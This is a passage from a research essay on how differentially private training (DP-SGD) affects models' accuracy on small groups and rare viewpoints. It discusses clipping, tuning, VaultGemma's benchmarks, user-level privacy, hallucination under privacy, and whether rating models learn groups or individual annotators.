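$$\frac{C}{\varepsilon b}+\frac{1}{b}\sum_{\text{group}}\max(0,\,|g|-C)$$

The first term comes from the noise and the second from clipping. In the batch with five holders and 245 others, with an epsilon of 1 for that batch, a clipping bound of 2 is ideal for the majority. Their error is at most 0.008, but the holders' error could be 8.4, nearly all of it from clipping. Raising the clipping bound to 10 would cut the holders' figure to 2 and raise the majority's only to 0.04. If a developer sets one clipping bound to suit the typical respondent, the holders' error can be much larger than it needs to be.

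Later research supports the view that a group's size is only part of the problem. *Neither Private Nor Fair* (2020) reports large effects on minority subgroups even when the groups were almost the same size and the privacy guarantee was loose. *Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions and Learning Tasks* (Fioretto, Tran and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence that accuracy falls more for examples with unusually large input values and for those close to the model's decision boundary (the line between one answer and another), where a small random change to the model is enough to change its answer. A theoretical analysis, *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026), identifies three sources of unequal losses: the strength of each group's distinguishing features, how severely the algorithm clips the group's gradients, and the group's share of the data.

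Ruth's view is particularly vulnerable because it lies close to a boundary. Her denomination differs from the majority on only a few questions, so a model trained with differential privacy might easily fail to distinguish its members from everyone else. It would have less trouble with an equally small group that differed on every question.

### Which rare examples a private model can still learn

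*Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (Zhang, Xie et al., 2026) analyses how DP-SGD trains a simple two-layer network on rare examples. In its model of the data, each example combines a signal shared by its whole class with a pattern that varies from example to example but is still somewhat typical of the class. The paper calls this second part "noise", although it contains useful information.

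The network can therefore classify a new case correctly by learning the shared signal if it is strong, or by memorizing the varying patterns if the signal is weak. Memorizing works when the patterns differ enough between classes. Clipping and privacy noise interfere with both, but memorization is more fragile because the noise affects it in proportion to the square root of the number of dimensions. If the noise is strong enough, adding more atypical examples to the training data stops helping.

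The theorem compares upper limits on the two errors, so it doesn't strictly prove that the error on rare examples is larger. The experiments are more direct evidence. On artificial data, private networks were almost perfectly accurate when the shared signal was strong, but much less accurate when it was weak. On handwritten digits and small photographs, with an epsilon of 8, ordinary networks were about equally accurate on typical and atypical images, while private networks were clearly less accurate on the atypical ones.

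People who hold the same perspective might share a clear signal, such as a ticked denomination box or a standard phrase they all use. If enough people tick the box, a private model could learn what that implies about their views on ventilators. If they share no such signal, and the model has to recognize them by their resemblance to particular respondents, DP-SGD would suppress the information required to do so. This fits the earlier result that learning a few fixed details takes far less memorization than learning a faint pattern spread across many answers.

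### Why some studies find no extra loss

Berrada, De and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, concluded that private training doesn't have to widen gaps between groups. They took a network pretrained on 14 million public images of ordinary things and used DP-SGD to train it further on chest X-rays. They measured AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a patient who has a condition than to one who doesn't. On CheXpert, a set of 224,000 X-rays, the private model reached 89.24% at an epsilon of 8, compared with 89.97% for the same network trained without privacy. Even at an epsilon of 1, it reached 86.34%.

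Berrada and colleagues then compared patients by combinations of age, sex and race in a second set of 377,000 X-rays, averaging over 20 training runs. The gaps between these subgroups and the whole population were not systematically larger in the private models. Results varied more for small subgroups, but the average difference was close to zero for subgroups of every size. They add that the private models might still do worse on very small subgroups, and that the privacy guarantee doesn't cover the images used for pretraining.

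Poor tuning may also explain unequal losses. Before training, developers choose hyperparameters such as the clipping bound, the batch size and the learning rate (how far the parameters move at each step). Settings that work well for ordinary training often work poorly for private training. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2023 study by de Oliveira and colleagues found that DP-SGD need not make a model less fair if developers choose the settings specifically for private training.

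Demelius and colleagues tested this on six datasets with small networks, no pretraining and an epsilon of 5. They compared ordinary training, DP-SGD with the ordinary settings, and DP-SGD with settings tuned for it. Tuning improved overall accuracy on all six datasets, but its effect on the gap between groups was inconsistent. The table counts statistically significant changes. AUC-PR is a related measure that emphasizes finding the positive cases.

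| Measure of the gap | Datasets where DP-SGD widened it | Datasets where tuning narrowed it | Datasets where tuning removed DP-SGD's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 1 |
| AUC | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 1 |
| AUC-PR | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 2 |

Part of the disagreement comes from how the gap is measured. In the Adult data, DP-SGD widened the gap in accuracy but not in AUC. De Oliveira and colleagues used AUC. When Demelius and colleagues re-examined those results, they found a significantly larger AUC gap before tuning in only two of the five datasets, which left little for tuning to fix in the other three.

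A model can have a high AUC and still make the kind of error that matters for a rare view, because AUC depends only on how the model ranks people. Suppose some members of Ruth's denomination follow its teaching on ventilators and others don't. A model gives the first group a 45% chance of answering "do not stop" and the second group a 30% chance. It ranks everyone in the first group above everyone in the second, so its AUC within the denomination is perfect. But if it predicts whichever answer is more likely, it gets every member of the first group wrong. Berrada and colleagues' comparison of subgroups would not have detected this kind of loss.

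The groups also differ in how much they resemble everyone else. Signs of disease on an X-ray look broadly similar in patients of different sexes and races, so a model can learn most of what it needs about a small demographic group from other patients. It can't learn most of what it needs about the digit 8 from other digits, because an 8 looks different from all of them. A rare view is more like the digit than the demographic group, because its holders are defined by answering differently from other people. Evidence that private models treat demographic groups equally is therefore reassuring about how they treat Ruth as a woman of her age, but it is weak evidence of how they treat her as the holder of a rare view.

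Pretraining is probably the third reason, and it fits Theorem 4.8. The theorem's limit depends on p, how well the rest of the data predicts a singleton's label. Pretraining adds information from outside the sensitive data, which can raise p. If a pretrained model could guess a singleton's label correctly 90% of the time, privacy could reduce accuracy on that singleton by at most ten points, compared with up to 50 if the model could only guess at random between yes and no. A pretrained model also has less to learn from DP-SGD. It already has features that distinguish images, so the remaining task is more like learning a strong shared signal than memorizing individual patterns.

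But pretraining can't be the whole explanation. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's networks for faces and for animals and plants also started from public images, and they still lost more accuracy on small groups. Berrada and colleagues report that their finding also held for models they trained from scratch on smaller datasets from earlier studies. They suspect that the large gaps in earlier work came from private models that were much less accurate than ordinary ones. Berrada and colleagues used far larger batches than ordinary training usually does and tuned the amount of noise carefully, while Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov only had enough computing time to fully train their animal and plant classifier with one set of training settings.

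Demelius and colleagues' results suggest that good tuning isn't enough to prevent wider accuracy gaps when a small network has to learn everything from private data. On the digits and on photographs of faces, even their best private models had larger gaps than ordinary ones. The evidence is most consistent with small extra losses when a model is well trained and already has useful features, and the groups mostly need the same predictions. For a rare perspective, the first two conditions may hold but not the third. Pretraining on general text could help a model distinguish stopping a treatment from not starting one, but it wouldn't teach the model which answer Ruth's denomination gives unless the text included it.

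Tuning a model's settings also uses up some privacy. Papernot and Steinke (2021) showed in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* that choosing settings from non-private training runs can leak information about the data. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the leak is modest if every trial run is private. Demelius and colleagues did not count this leak in their epsilon of 5.

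### Can better training methods close the gap?

Giving a small group's examples more weight in training breaks DP-SGD's guarantee unless the developer also adds more noise. If one person's record counts ten times, it can change the model by ten times as much as the noise was meant to hide.

Xu and colleagues propose a separate clipping bound for each group. Their algorithm, DPSGD-F, counts how many of a group's gradients exceed a base bound, adds noise to the count, and sets a higher bound for groups in which a larger share exceed it. If all of the holders' gradients exceeded the base bound, but only half of those in the whole batch did, the holders would get three times the base bound and everyone else about twice. The algorithm then has to scale its noise to the largest bound. Fioretto and colleagues point out that this makes noise a bigger source of unequal losses. Xu and colleagues report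 that the method equalizes the loss of accuracy between groups.

This requires the developer to know each person's group, and it works only if the groups are big enough to count. If the survey includes ten people who hold the view, 19 out of 20 batches of 250 contain none of them, and a noisy count of zero gives the algorithm no useful information.

Adaptive scaling doesn't need group labels. *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (2022) argues that the main problem is that clipping changes the direction of the total gradient, as it did when the holders' push fell from a tenth of the majority's to a fiftieth. Its algorithm, DPSGD-Global-Adapt, shrinks all gradients by the same factor, so their proportions stay the same. In that batch, dividing everything by 10 would leave pushes of 5 and 49. This restores the balance between the groups by weakening the majority's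 push, but the holders' push against the noise is still 5, as it was after clipping.

That may be why the results are mixed. After Demelius and colleagues tuned both methods, adaptive scaling left a smaller accuracy gap than ordinary DP-SGD on two of six datasets. It seldom made the results worse, so they consider it a reasonable alternative. A related method in *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) adjusts the clipping bound during training but never lets it fall below a chosen minimum. This preserves more of the gradients from minorities and from groups that a model easily confuses with others.

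A third approach is to train for the worst-off group. *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation* (2022) combines DP-SGD with Group DRO, which minimizes the highest group loss instead of the average loss. An algorithm in *Differentially Private Worst-group Risk Minimization* (2024) gives each group a weight and repeatedly picks a group according to those weights. It draws two new examples from that group, trains on one, and uses a noisy measurement of the loss on the other to update the group's weight, so that groups with high losses are picked more often.

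This assumes that the developer can always get new examples from the group that is doing worst, which isn't true when only one person is known to hold a view. The number of examples needed also rises with the number of groups. One term in the algorithm's error limit is √(m/(Kε²)), where m is the number of groups and K is the total number of examples. With 10,000 views and an epsilon of 1, keeping that term at 0.1 requires a million examples, or 100 per view, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Worst-group training may suit a few large groups, but it doesn't fix the shortage of data for many rare views.

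Developers can also switch to another private method, such as PATE, in which many models train on separate parts of the data and then vote, with added noise, on the labels for a final model. Fioretto and colleagues cite a comparison in which PATE had less unequal effects across groups than DP-SGD. But each respondent's data trains only one of the voting models, so Ruth's view would almost certainly be outvoted unless other models had learned it from someone else.

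Some fairness methods try to equalize how often each group gets a positive prediction, which would be the wrong goal for representing perspectives. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* lists an accuracy of 83.0% for a private neural network with a fairness constraint and an epsilon of 0.1, against 84.1% for an ordinary network. The difference between groups in their rates of positive predictions fell from 0.131 to 0.048. Equal rates make sense for loans or job interviews, but in the survey they would mean predicting the majority's answers for people who disagree with the majority. According to *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, researchers still poorly understand how fairness methods, privacy protections and the choice of model combine to affect different subpopulations.

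### Should minorities get weaker privacy?

Feldman also suggests using different privacy parameters for different subgroups if the gain in accuracy justifies the added privacy risk. In his ten-label example, raising the smaller group's epsilon from 1.8 to 2.3 would remove the limit on how accurately the model can label that group's singletons.

The objection is that people in small groups would get less protection, although a leak may hurt them more. Yu and colleagues found weaker protection for groups with poor accuracy, so small groups may already have less in practice. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) reports that groups that contribute more to the gradients during private training face higher risks of leakage. Methods that preserve more of a small group's gradients to improve its accuracy can therefore also increase its risk of leakage.

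*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) links memorization to accuracy on small groups in an experiment with handwritten digits. The researchers coloured three-quarters of the even digits red and three-quarters of the odd digits blue. Digits with the less common colour for their class formed the minorities. The researchers then planted a test record in the data, attacked the model, and calculated the smallest epsilon consistent with the attack's success. Epsilon was 1.145 when the record belonged to a minority and 0.043 when it belonged to a majority. Their defence, which filters out records prone to memorization, removed minority examples more often and reduced accuracy on those groups. They argue that this bias is in some sense unavoidable for any method that performs well in such audits, because such a method has to prevent memorization.

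Group-specific clipping also gives groups unequal privacy. Under DPSGD-F, the group with the highest clipping bound gets the promised epsilon, and the other groups get stronger protection. If the holders' bound is 3 and everyone else's is 2, the others' epsilon is about two-thirds of the holders'. This seems easier to justify than raising the minority's epsilon, because everyone gets at least the promised protection, but the holders would still be easier targets for an attacker than everyone else.

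Ruth might accept a weaker guarantee so that hospitals understand her denomination better, while another member might prefer to remain hidden. Setting one epsilon for the whole denomination would override one member's preference, and the developer would need a list of members to apply it. Recruiting more people who hold the view avoids having to choose between them. Going from ten to twenty would make the view stand out from the noise as much as doubling everyone's epsilon would, and the original ten would keep the guarantee they had.

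## What do language models trained with differential privacy lose?

The largest public language model trained entirely with differential privacy recalls far fewer facts than an ordinary model of the same size, and it does somewhat worse on most other tests. In smaller experiments, models lost rare facts first, but with strong privacy they also failed to learn facts that appeared hundreds of times during training. Nobody appears to have measured whether language models trained with differential privacy also lose the values of small groups.

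### VaultGemma

Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters, in September 2025. It used DP-SGD for all of the model's pretraining, the first stage in which a language model learns to predict text (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025, *VaultGemma*). The training data was 13 trillion tokens, mostly English, from web pages, code and science articles. Epsilon is at most 2, delta is about one in nine billion, and the privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026), in *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, call it the only public large language model pretrained with DP-SGD, and no larger one seems to have appeared since.

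The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of about the same size, and with GPT-2, from 2019. The scores come from the technical report and Google's model card, *vaultgemma 1b*.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Easy science questions (ARC-e) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
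| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 68.0% | 77.4% | 70.5% |
| Yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 62.0% | 68.8% | 61.8% |
| Social common sense (SocialIQA) | 46.2% | 49.3% | not reported |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from five years earlier. The gap between VaultGemma, a privately trained model, and Gemma 3 is widest on trivia, where VaultGemma gets less than a third as many answers right, and narrowest on social situations. A trivia answer can depend on a fact that few texts mention, while ordinary social behaviour appears in a great many. We would expect this pattern if privacy mainly removes information with few sources, but the scores don't prove it, because the trivia questions aren't multiple choice and a weak model can't gain points by guessing as it can on the other tests.

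Sinha and colleagues tested the private model for memorization on about a million training passages, using the same reproduction test that Google DeepMind had used for Gemma 3. The private model reproduced none of the passages, exactly or approximately, whereas every ordinary Gemma model reproduced some passages.

*Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, a 2026 workshop paper by Diwan, Wang and Alabi, repeated the test on passages that occur several times in a public dataset. VaultGemma completed some of these, though about 30% fewer than comparable ordinary models did. The researchers couldn't confirm that the passages were in its training data. The two results are compatible because the guarantee covers one sequence at a time, and a repeated passage appears in many. If hundreds of websites print the creed of Ruth's denomination, a private model may be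 able to reproduce it. A paragraph about her father's last week would be equally unprotected if it appeared on as many websites.

### Why private models are small

DP-SGD adds the same amount of noise to each batch however many examples it contains, so a larger batch dilutes the noise. VaultGemma's batches held about 518,000 sequences each, and training ran on 2,048 of Google's AI chips. Computing power used for such large batches can't be used to train a bigger model.

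*Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang et al., 2025) measured this trade-off by training models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 levels of noise. For a given amount of computing power, the best model size was typically at least ten times smaller with privacy than without it. Dividing computing power well among model size, batch size and number of steps reduced the amount needed by a factor of 5 to 100 compared with baseline settings. But beyond some point, more computing power barely helped unless the developer also had more data or accepted a larger epsilon.

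These scaling laws predict a model's average error over all its text, so they can be misleading about rare views. Adding training data from ten million people who don't hold Ruth's view would lower the average error and make a larger model worthwhile, but, as in the survey, it wouldn't make her view any easier to detect. A developer who followed the laws could keep lowering the average error without the model ever learning what her denomination believes.

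### What protecting 1,024 tokens means

*VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), Google's announcement of the model, explains the guarantee informally. The model essentially doesn't learn a fact that appears in only one training sequence, but it can generally provide the fact if many sequences contain relevant information.

The formal guarantee is looser than this. With an epsilon of 2, one sequence can multiply the chance of an outcome by up to 7.4, so a 1% chance could become 7.4%. Under the general rule for groups, two sequences could raise that 1% chance to 55%, and three could raise it without limit. The bound on counterfactual memorization for a single sequence is 0.76, above Feldman's threshold of 0.5.

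In practice, one sequence probably has much less influence than that. Judging by the training settings, each sequence appeared in about four of the 100,000 batches, so it could push the model by at most about four times the clipping bound. The noise in any one direction added up to about 194 times the clipping bound. Matching that noise would take about 48 sequences, all pushing the same way. Teaching the model something probably takes more, because noise in all the other directions also degrades it.

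The general rule therefore no longer guarantees any protection to someone who wrote ten sequences, though a calculation specific to this model might. Ten sequences are also probably too few for the model to learn that person's view.

The protected unit also depends on how Google prepared the text. It split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together, so a 75,000-word memoir by Ruth would fill about 100 sequences, while her survey comment might share a sequence with a recipe. Some documents entered the training data up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit, so a short text that Ruth posted once could have had seven times the influence that the stated epsilon covers.

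A differential privacy guarantee that covers single training examples doesn't distinguish a view that 100 people each expressed once from a view that one person expressed 100 times. In the first case, the model could learn the view with little dependence on any individual. In the second, it would be learning how one person thinks. A test of whether the model can state the view would give the same result in both cases.

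### Protecting everything from one person

Sinha and McKenna say that protecting each user would be the better choice where developers know which data belong to whom. Developers often don't know this for text from the web, since many pages are anonymous or have several authors. People who filled in a survey or rated a chatbot's replies are easier to tell apart.

*Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* (Ganesh and Charles, 2025) compared two ways to fine-tune with user-level privacy. Both first cap the number of examples from each person and discard the rest. One method then samples examples at random, as in ordinary DP-SGD, and adds enough extra noise to protect everything a person contributed. The other samples people and puts all their remaining examples in the same batch. Sampling people usually worked better.

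Protecting all of a person's examples together takes significantly more noise than protecting each example separately, and the problem gets worse as models grow. A higher cap on the number of examples used from each person requires more noise, but a lower one discards more data. For the first method, Ganesh and Charles found that the median number of examples per person was a good cap. They also proved that earlier analyses had called for far more noise than necessary, because the guarantee weakens roughly in proportion to the cap, not exponentially.

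Suppose ten people who hold Ruth's view have each written 100 posts on a forum where the median is two. If the developer protects single posts, all 1,000 of their posts count. If the developer instead protects people, capping each at two posts, only 20 remain and the noise roughly doubles. The signal from the ten is then about 100 times weaker relative to the noise. That is a big loss if the model is meant to learn the view, but it comes from counting the holders as ten people instead of counting each post separately, regardless of who wrote it.

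Ganesh and Charles tested their methods by fine-tuning a pretrained model with 350 million parameters, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. They used news articles and posts from a programming forum. Both methods gave better results than the pretrained model alone, so protecting people is feasible at that size. They didn't report whether results also improved for uncommon topics or writers.

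For ratings, developers can use a narrower guarantee. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) defines one that covers all of a person's choices between chatbot replies but treats the prompts and replies as public. This protects a rater's pattern of judgment, which matters most for learning values. If Ruth wrote the prompt herself and described her father's illness in it, the guarantee would not cover her description.

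### Does privacy remove only rare facts?

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) found that language models trained with differential privacy lose more than rare facts. This loss is wider than one might expect, since differential privacy limits the effect of each training example and common facts appear in many. In place of the facts they failed to learn, the models hallucinated, generating false statements as if they were fact.

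They fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 articles related to AI and 231 on scientific topics, chosen because they weren't in GPT-J's pretraining data. They then had the model write the articles from their titles, split the results into individual claims, and had another model check each claim against Wikipedia. The table shows the average share of supported claims.

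| GPT-J | AI topics | Science topics |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned with epsilon 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned with epsilon 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Ordinary fine-tuning improved the model by only four or five points. Fine-tuning with differential privacy kept about a third of that gain on science topics. On AI topics, it kept about a fifth at an epsilon of 16 and none at 8. The drop at 16 on AI topics wasn't statistically significant, but human annotators who checked a sample of those articles also found more unsupported claims in the private model's versions. In the better articles, the share of supported claims fell from 54% to 32%.

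VaultGemma showed a larger gap. On the science topics, 39.5% of its claims were supported, compared with about 50% for both Gemma 3 1B and Gemma 2 2B. Gemma 2 2B is twice VaultGemma's size but was trained on the same mixture of data. VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2, which scored 39.1%, even though the articles were probably in VaultGemma's training data and GPT-2 predates them.

Ramesh and colleagues tested the effect of frequency by training GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of imaginary countries, which appeared between one and 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. A fact counted as learned if the model gave the right answer a probability of at least 50%. Without differential privacy, GPT-2 learned facts that appeared once per pass. At an epsilon of 30, it learned only those that appeared 60 times per pass. At 13 or below, it learned none, even though it had seen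 the most frequent ones 900 times. A version of GPT-2 without pretraining did worse.

The loss is concentrated on rare facts only under weak privacy, where the model learns frequent facts but not rare ones. As the privacy guarantee becomes stronger, a fact must appear more often for the model to learn it, until no fact in the experiment appears often enough.

The thresholds shouldn't be applied to other models. The training data for the invented facts was only about 580 sentences, in batches of 64, so the noise was averaged over few examples. VaultGemma can answer some trivia questions despite a much smaller epsilon, because it trained on billions of sequences. A developer can't tell from epsilon alone how many people must hold a view for a model to learn it.

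Theoretical results are more encouraging for very large datasets. *On the Price of Privacy for Language Identification and Generation* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyses an algorithm that must choose which of many candidate languages best fits its data, and proves that with any fixed epsilon, the error can fall as fast as the best known rate without privacy. For generating new valid text, the loss from privacy depends partly on what public information the algorithm has in advance. But these results assume that the amount of data grows without limit while the mix of text stays the same. Under that assumption, even a view held by one person in a million would eventually have thousands of holders in the data, so the results don't help a developer whose dataset contains only ten such people.

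Private models also produce false statements, which is worse than leaving gaps. One article in the test was about AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's coding agent. At an epsilon of 16, GPT-J repeatedly described AlphaEvolve as a first-person shooter game with missions and weapons. Ordinary fine-tuning also produced errors about it, but Ramesh and colleagues found that private training spreads probability over more possible next words, which makes false continuations more likely. If the same happens with perspectives, a private model that hadn't learned what Ruth's denomination teaches about ventilators might invent a doctrine, which would probably be worse for a hospital than an answer of "I don't know."

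### Personal data in public pretraining text

Few developers can afford to pretrain a model privately. The usual alternative is to apply differential privacy only when fine-tuning an ordinary pretrained model on sensitive data. Sinha and colleagues, citing Florian Tramèr, Gautam Kamath and Nicholas Carlini, object that text on the public web also contains personal information, which a model may have memorized before private fine-tuning begins. Fine-tuning doesn't erase that information, so calling the finished model private can give a false sense of security. The risk is greater if anyone can download the model and probe it without restriction.

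Suppose Ruth wrote about her father's death on a public forum in 2015 and answered the survey ten years later. A developer who fine-tunes a model on the survey with differential privacy protects her survey answers. Her forum post remains as exposed as before, even though it may describe the same events in more detail.

Results from Ramesh and colleagues support part of this objection. The researchers found no significant difference between private and ordinary fine-tuning in how accurately GPT-J wrote about topics from its pretraining data. This is encouraging for accuracy, but it also suggests that private fine-tuning leaves what the model memorized in pretraining largely intact.

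The objection matters even more for rare views than for privacy in general. If a pretrained model already predicts Ruth's view well, the developer may conclude that training with differential privacy loses almost nothing. But if the model learned that view from three people's blog posts, it may have had to memorize those people, who were outside the survey and had no privacy protection. This problem doesn't arise if the model learned the view from the clergy's pamphlet. To find out which source the model learned from, a developer would have to search the pretraining data, which few developers publish.

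VaultGemma avoids this problem because its privacy guarantee covers the pretraining text. A developer could fine-tune it on the survey with differential privacy and have protection at both stages, but the starting model answers 11% of trivia questions correctly.

### Has anyone measured the loss of minority values?

No published study appears to have compared how well private and ordinary language models represent the values of small groups. The research on facts is only indirect evidence. Each fact has one correct answer, and Ramesh and colleagues repeated it in the same words, whereas people who share a view express it differently and disagree about details. A view is therefore probably harder to learn from the same number of texts, although one that resembles more common views could be easier.

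In the closest study, *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, Qi, Wang and Wang (2026) trained models to predict answers to 94 questions from the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion and gender equality. Without differential privacy, one model's average error was 9.2% of the answer scale. With DP-SGD, it never fell below 14.5%, even at an epsilon above 500, which guarantees practically no privacy.

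Randomized response, which protects only the answers, gave better results. It keeps each answer with a certain probability and otherwise replaces it with a random alternative. The average error was 8.9%, slightly below the error without privacy. But epsilon was 16, so the chance of changing an answer to a four-option question was less than one in a million.

In this test, the models learned only the median answer to each question. If 3% of respondents moved from a mild majority answer to the most extreme one on the same side, the median would stay the same. A model could score perfectly without any information about who disagrees with the majority or how strongly.

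Qi and colleagues also trained a model on the full spread of answers in each country, using a second set of opinion surveys. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, similarity to the human answers rose from 0.69 to 0.84 with ordinary training, but only to about 0.70 with DP-SGD. This test comes closer to measuring minority values because the spread includes unpopular answers. However, they reported only averages, which could change little even if the model lost every unpopular answer.

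Studies of social bias measure how models treat or describe groups. A model with no stereotypes about Ruth's denomination might still be unable to describe what its members think. Tenorio and colleagues tested whether VaultGemma prefers stereotyped sentences to similar ones without the stereotype. In a set covering nine kinds of bias, it preferred the stereotype 58% of the time, compared with 63% for Gemma 3 1B and 64% for Gemma 2 2B, where 50% would be neutral. Results were mixed when the models wrote freely, and the tests that required answering questions or classifying people were mostly too hard for all three. *Does Differential Privacy Impact Bias in Pretrained NLP Models?* (Islam, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that private fine-tuning can increase bias against protected groups, depending on the data and the strength of the privacy guarantee.

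A study of minority values would also have to avoid mistaking noise for representation. In Qi and colleagues' second test, models trained with strong privacy spread their predictions over more answers than people did. This makes unpopular answers look better represented, but it can also inflate answers that nobody gives. With randomized response at an epsilon of 1 and four possible answers, an answer that 3% of people give makes up 18.4% of the altered data, and one that nobody gives makes up 17.5%. A statistician could detect that difference in a survey of 50,000 people. But if only ten of them gave the answer, they would add about three to a count of roughly 8,700, which typically varies by about 85 through chance.

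## Do models learn group perspectives or individual annotators?

Models trained on people's ratings of texts mostly learn how particular people judge, and learn much less about the demographic groups those people belong to. The evidence comes from annotator modelling, which trains a model to predict each annotator's own rating instead of the average or majority rating. Stating a new annotator's group in the input should improve the model's predictions of her ratings if it has learned how the group judges, but not if it has learned only how individual annotators judge.

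### Five rating tasks

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested this on five existing datasets that record who gave each rating.

| Task | What people rated | Texts | Annotators | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimacy | Tweets | 1,993 | 261 | 12,516 |
| Offensiveness | Reddit comments | 1,500 | 262 | 13,036 |
| Politeness | Emails | 3,718 | 506 | 25,042 |
| Safety | Conversations with a chatbot | 350 | 104 | 36,050 |
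| Sentiment | Tweets | 14,071 | 1,481 | 60,654 |

Altogether, 2,614 annotators gave 147,297 ratings. In the safety task, each annotator rated nearly all the conversations. In the other tasks, each rated 40 to 50 texts on average.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an open language model, to predict how a given person rated a given text. They compared four kinds of input: the text alone, the text with the annotator's age, gender, race and education, the text with an arbitrary ID number, and the text with both the demographics and the ID. They trained each version 30 times with different random seeds because they expected the differences between versions to be small. They measured performance with macro-averaged F1, which gives each point on the rating scale equal weight, so a model can't score well by always predicting the most common rating.

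They also split the data in two ways. In the first, the test set contained new texts rated by annotators from the training set. In the second, it contained ratings from new annotators, although the training set may have included other people's ratings of the same texts.

### Known people and new people

For known annotators, adding demographics improved predictions on all five tasks. Adding IDs improved them much more, and adding demographics to IDs made no substantial difference. An ID number has no meaning of its own, so any gain from it must have come from the annotator's other ratings.

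For new annotators, neither IDs nor demographics gave more than a negligible improvement over the text alone. This was inevitable for IDs, since an ID that wasn't in the training data can't help. The demographic result is more surprising, because a model that had learned from dozens of women in their fifties how that group tends to rate tweets should have predicted another such woman's ratings a little better.

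IDs also helped the model predict disagreement. Orlikowski and colleagues split each task's texts into those on which annotators mostly agreed and those on which they were more divided, then compared the predicted spread of ratings with the real one. Models with IDs came closest on the divisive texts, and in every task except offensiveness they predicted the spread almost as well for those texts as for the others. The kind of input made much less difference on texts where annotators mostly agreed.

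A developer who wants a model to show that people disagree therefore has a reason to give it annotator IDs. But the disagreement it reproduces is among the people in the training data, so IDs can't add a view that none of them hold.

### How four attributes identify a person

Demographics helped with known annotators but not with new ones, which suggests that the model was using them as a substitute for an ID. Age, gender, race and education together are often enough to single out one person. Three genders, six racial categories, ten age bands and five levels of education would give 900 combinations, and the offensiveness task has only 262 annotators. In the intimacy task, just one annotator was a Pacific Islander man aged 45 to 49 with no education beyond high school.

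To check this explanation, Orlikowski and colleagues compared annotators with a unique combination of attributes to annotators with the most common combinations. Demographics improved predictions most for the unique annotators and gave no consistent or substantial gain for the others.

In the sentiment task, the most common profile was a white woman in her fifties with some college education or an associate's degree, which described 86 people. At an average of about 29 training ratings per person, the model had roughly 2,500 ratings from these women, compared with about 29 from someone with a unique profile. If the profile itself predicted ratings, the model should have learned far more about the 86 women, but the profile was useful when it identified one person.

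The researchers acknowledge that people with rare profiles may instead have had experiences that really do affect their judgment more. A Black woman in her eighties who left school early might rate tweets differently from most people because of the life her profile reflects. The experiment can't rule this out because nobody else in the data has her profile, so there is no way to test whether similar people would rate tweets as she does.

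Ruth's survey has the same problem. If she is the only respondent from her denomination, the denomination identifies her. A model could use it to predict her answers very well, and a developer might conclude that the model had learned the denomination's perspective. But when predicting another member's answers, the model would probably treat Ruth's personal exception for feeding tubes as part of the religion.

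### What the model has learned about a person

In the test with known annotators, all the texts were new, so the model couldn't have repeated stored ratings. It must have learned how each person tends to rate and applied that to the new texts. This is useful generalization, and, as with Ruth's forty answers, it may involve very little label memorization.

What the model learns from an annotator's ID is still information about an individual. Together, the two data splits roughly show that the advantage from a person's ID disappears when a developer removes all of her ratings instead of one. The model can't get that information from other people's ratings. Anyone with her ID and access to the model could use it to predict how she would react to messages she never agreed to rate. If the input contains demographics instead of an ID, her age, gender, race and education may be enough.

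How much this reveals depends on the pattern. Some annotators may give higher ratings than others, and a model could capture that with a single number for each annotator, without learning much about their values. If a model had learned from an ID only that Ruth tends to choose the stronger of two answers, it would predict her choices better without representing her view on ventilators. Higher accuracy on known people is therefore evidence that a model has learned something about them, but not that it has learned their perspectives.

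### Why demographics look better in some studies

In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) got what looks like the opposite result. They trained a model to predict how offensive individual annotators found online comments, on a scale from 0 to 4. Some versions also received the annotator's demographics or answers to a short survey about online content, such as whether toxic posts are a problem. The table shows the average error.

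| Input | Average error |
|---|---|
| Text only | 0.88 |
| Text and ID | 0.92 |
| Text and demographics | 0.79 |
| Text and survey answers | 0.79 |
| Text, demographics and survey answers | 0.69 |
| Text, demographics, survey answers and ID | 0.74 |

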